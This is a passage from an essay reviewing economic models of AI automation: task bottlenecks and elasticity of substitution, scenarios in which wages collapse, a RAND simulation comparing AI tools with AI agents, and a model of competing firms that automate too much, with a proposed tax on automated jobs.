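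Suppose a product needs an hour of work on each of ten tasks, and extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another. A hundred workers, ten on each task, finish ten products an hour. Machines then take over nine of the tasks at no cost. If the 90 workers who did them stop working, output stays at ten products an hour, because ten people are still doing the tenth task. If all 90 move to the tenth task, output rises tenfold, to 100 products an hour. Further improvement in the nine automated tasks can't raise it above that, which is Amdahl's law again, applied to an economy instead of a single job.

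The limit is less strict if firms can partly replace one task with more of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero in the example and higher when replacement is easier. If *h* is the share of tasks left to people, a formula from Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, implies that output per worker can rise by a factor of at most

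(1/*h*)^(1/(1 − σ))

for values of σ below one, even with unlimited machines. When *h* is 10%, the limit is tenfold if σ is zero, about 27-fold if σ is 0.3, as Jones and Tonetti assume, and a hundredfold if σ is 0.5, as Korinek and Suh assume. A small change in an uncertain number therefore makes an enormous difference.

Jones and Tonetti's own illustrations give much smaller gains. They suppose machines become infinitely productive at all the thinking work people do with computers, which they take to be a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, total output rises by less than a fifth. But this calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, as if the 90 workers were sent home, so it is a reasonable guide only to the first few months, before people have found other work.

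History suggests that bottlenecks matter. By Jones and Tonetti's rough measure, machines did 33% of American businesses' tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, but the share of income going to the owners of machines and other capital rose only from 35% to 42%. Businesses still paid most of their income to people for doing the remaining tasks.

### The reward for automating the last tasks

A bottleneck makes the remaining human work more valuable. In the ten-task example, a product takes ten hours of human work, so an hour is worth a tenth of a product. Once machines do nine of the tasks for free, a product takes one hour of human work, and competition for workers would raise the value of that hour to a whole product.

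Now suppose a machine could do the tenth task, but each use costs as much as half a product. At first it is five times as expensive as a worker, so nobody buys it. When two human tasks are left, it costs the same as a worker. When only one is left, it costs half as much. The machine hasn't improved, but automating the other tasks has made it worth buying.

But the reward has a limit, because no firm will pay more for one part of the work than the whole product is worth. If each use of the machine cost one and a half times what the product is worth, firms would keep their workers however scarce workers became. Some tasks could remain this expensive to automate for a long time, and customers may insist on a person for others. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as comforting an elderly patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional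 sport.

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. Whether machines can ever do the last few tasks makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

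If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060 unless people still do some essential tasks. Infinite output is impossible, so the equations no longer describe a real economy at that point, but the result shows how much growth depends on the last tasks to be automated. Charles Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

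Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks bottlenecks largely explain why economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. Some critics accept the theory but dispute the dates. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to happen earlier and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios discussed there.

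The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index supports the critics on work done at a computer, where machines are catching up much faster than they have in the average industry since 1950. But the bottlenecks that are hardest to remove are likely to be in physical work and dealing with other people, which the index doesn't measure.

### Will people run out of tasks?

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises at a steady rate. The main uncertainty is whether there is a limit to how difficult human work gets. If there is, because the brain itself is limited, machines will eventually be able to do every task people can. If there are always harder tasks, people will always have some that machines can't do.

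They simulate four possibilities:

| Scenario | Tasks only people can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
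| Bout of automation | Most disappear quickly, but some hard ones remain | Grows more slowly after the initial bout | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Wages can therefore collapse while there are still tasks that only people can do. If automation moves faster than firms can build machines, too many workers compete for too few remaining tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has enough machines to do ten times as much work as all its people. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as that share grows from 83% to 91%. Building more machines makes workers scarce again, which is why wages recover in the last scenario. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises these results and warns that fast automation may lower wages even if full automation never arrives.

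A collapse in wages also reduces the reward for automating the last tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages eventually fall so low that firms employ people alongside machines on tasks that machines can already do. Machines then do a smaller share of the work than they could. A society can also choose to reserve some jobs for people, such as priests and judges. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even if machines were able to do everything.

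We can learn little from these results about whether competition speeds up automation. Korinek and Suh set in advance how fast machines improve, and use a single firm to represent all the firms in the economy. Jones and Tonetti also use a single representative firm, but in their model machines improve through research. In both models, competition makes firms choose the cheapest method and pay the going wage, but no firm tries to get ahead of another.

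### A world of tools and a world of agents

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Tobias Sytsma (2025) of the research organisation RAND compared an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one in which AI agents can work alone. He ran 1,000 simulations of each economy over the period 2025 to 2045, drawing the most uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. For example, an agent might do as much work as one person or as ten, and a country might spend from 0.3% to 10% of its output on AI hardware.

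Both economies produce goods according to the formula

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

where *Y* is output, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, *A* is technology and *L* is labour. In the tool world, *L* includes only people. In the agent world, it also includes agents, whose number grows as the economy builds more computing hardware. Researchers improve *A* in both worlds, but each new idea is harder to find than the last. Tools make human researchers 10% to 90% more productive, while agents can do research themselves.

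The agent world's economy grew by an average of 5.8% a year and the tool world's by 2.0%. The mean gap was 3.8 percentage points and the median was 2.6. By 2045 the agent world's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the tool world's.

The average is much higher than the typical result because a few runs produced explosive growth. If the agent world grows at its median rate of 4.6% a year and the tool world at 2.0%, the agent economy is about 1.65 times as large as the tool economy after 20 years, which is still a very large gain but less than half the headline figure.

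The tool world came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs, the agents were few and inefficient. The research equation for the agent world also leaves out the boost tools give human researchers, which probably explains how a world with extra workers could fall behind.

Sytsma says the agent world's lead is unsurprising, because he defined the tool world so that the human population limits its growth. Agents can multiply as fast as a country can build hardware, while the American population grows by less than 1% a year. The formula also makes tools less useful than they are in practice, because they raise output only by helping researchers. Better software doesn't directly let an accountant finish more accounts, for example. The tool world grows only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than an economy with no AI.

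The study has no competing firms. Sytsma models one advanced economy and draws its spending on AI hardware at random, so no company decides whether to buy a tool or an agent, and no country responds to a rival. If his figures are roughly right, they show the size of the gains that companies and governments might compete for. He estimates that if agents could start to multiply themselves a year earlier, the gain would typically be worth about 60% of a year's output. He also assumes that agents are safe and that workers who lose their jobs don't disrupt the economy.

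His two worlds also differ in both generality and autonomy. He describes tools as narrow systems that assist people, and agents as general systems that replace them. A self-driving taxi, which is narrow but replaces a driver, doesn't clearly belong in either world. The gap in growth between the two worlds comes from adding workers who aren't people, so enough specialised machines that could work alone might produce much of the same growth.

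### When rivals automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model competing firms. Each firm keeps all the money it saves by replacing a worker. The worker then spends less, but the resulting drop in sales falls partly on the firm's rivals. Firms therefore automate more than they would if they decided together.

Suppose seven identical firms pay $100 for each job, and AI could do each job for $30, saving $70. A replaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the $70 they don't recover on this industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The firm that replaced the worker loses $5 of that, a seventh, and its six rivals lose the other $30.

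Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so suppose the cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from $0 for the easiest to $100 for the hardest. Each firm will automate until this cost reaches $65, its $70 saving minus its own $5 loss, and so replace 65% of its workers. If the firms acted together, they would count the whole $35 loss and stop at 35%.

With *s* for the saving per job, ℓ for the industry's lost sales, *N* for the number of firms and *k* for the fitting cost of the hardest job, each firm automates a share

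(*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

of its jobs, while the best share for all of them together is (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The number of rivals has a large effect on both automation and profit:

| Firms in the industry | Jobs each firm automates | Change in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +$6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | +$4.59 |
| 7 | 65% | +$1.63 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 |

A monopolist doesn't automate too much in this model, because it bears the whole loss. With very many firms, competition eliminates the entire gain in profit, and twice as many workers lose their jobs as under a monopoly. A firm that automated less would still lose sales when its rivals replaced workers. Acemoglu's model of the direction of innovation also produces too much automation, but for a reason that applies even to a firm with no rivals.

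Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make strong assumptions to keep the basic model simple. The firms are identical, belong to one industry, and decide only once. Wages stay fixed, AI does each job exactly as well as a person, and the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products.

They then relax several of these assumptions. Falling wages narrow the gap between how much firms automate and what would be best for them jointly, but don't close it. Spending by owners also narrows it. If owners spent half their profits on the industry's products, the seven firms in the example would automate about 61% of jobs instead of 65%. Letting new firms enter doesn't solve the problem either. If AI produces more than a worker in each job, the gap widens because each firm tries to take customers from the others, but they all expand together and none gains market share.

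The result reverses if replaced workers move to better-paid jobs. Each replacement then increases the industry's sales, but the firm responsible gets only part of the increase, so competing firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely to happen soon, because workers who lost jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting falls in income.

The example's most questionable assumption is that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products, which is far too high for almost any real industry. At 5%, the seven firms would automate 69.5% of jobs, and the best joint share would be 66.5%, a gap of only three points. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem would be worse in a model with many industries, since workers cut their spending in all of them. Lost wages do reduce spending across industries, but owners and AI suppliers also spend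 money in other industries, so the overall effect depends on how much less of each dollar they spend than the workers did.

There is little evidence yet that this is happening. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign would be profits falling in an industry as its firms laid off large numbers of workers, and that layoffs haven't reached the necessary scale. If it does happen, they recommend a tax on each automated job equal to the loss that automating the job causes rivals. In the example, a $30 tax would bring the seven firms back to 35%. A universal basic income would help people who lose their jobs, but it wouldn't change what a firm saves by replacing one more worker.

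### One machine or many?

Most of these models describe automation as a share of tasks. Like Acemoglu's model of innovation, they don't distinguish one general agent from thousands of specialised programs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's result would be the same either way, because a firm saves $70 on a job whatever kind of machine replaces the worker.

The task rule compares a worker with a machine that already exists. It leaves out the cost of developing a separate machine for each task, and therefore the savings from using one general model for many tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines become able to do a rare task at the same time as a common one of equal difficulty. That would be plausible with a general model. But if developers had to build a system for each task, they would start with the common ones, and people would keep the rare ones for longer.

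Bottlenecks could favour specialised systems when the same one lasts for years, and general systems when they move often. When one task holds up everything else, firms may pay enough to justify a specialised machine for it, even if the task is obscure. But once that machine works, another task becomes the bottleneck. A general system might be able to start on the new task immediately, while a specialised one would need more development.

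Autonomy is also very simple in these models, where either a person or a machine does each task. Gwern's point about human checking would fit, since checking could be another task that becomes a bottleneck. But the models don't include losses from a machine's mistakes, so we can't use them to work out when a human check is worth its cost.
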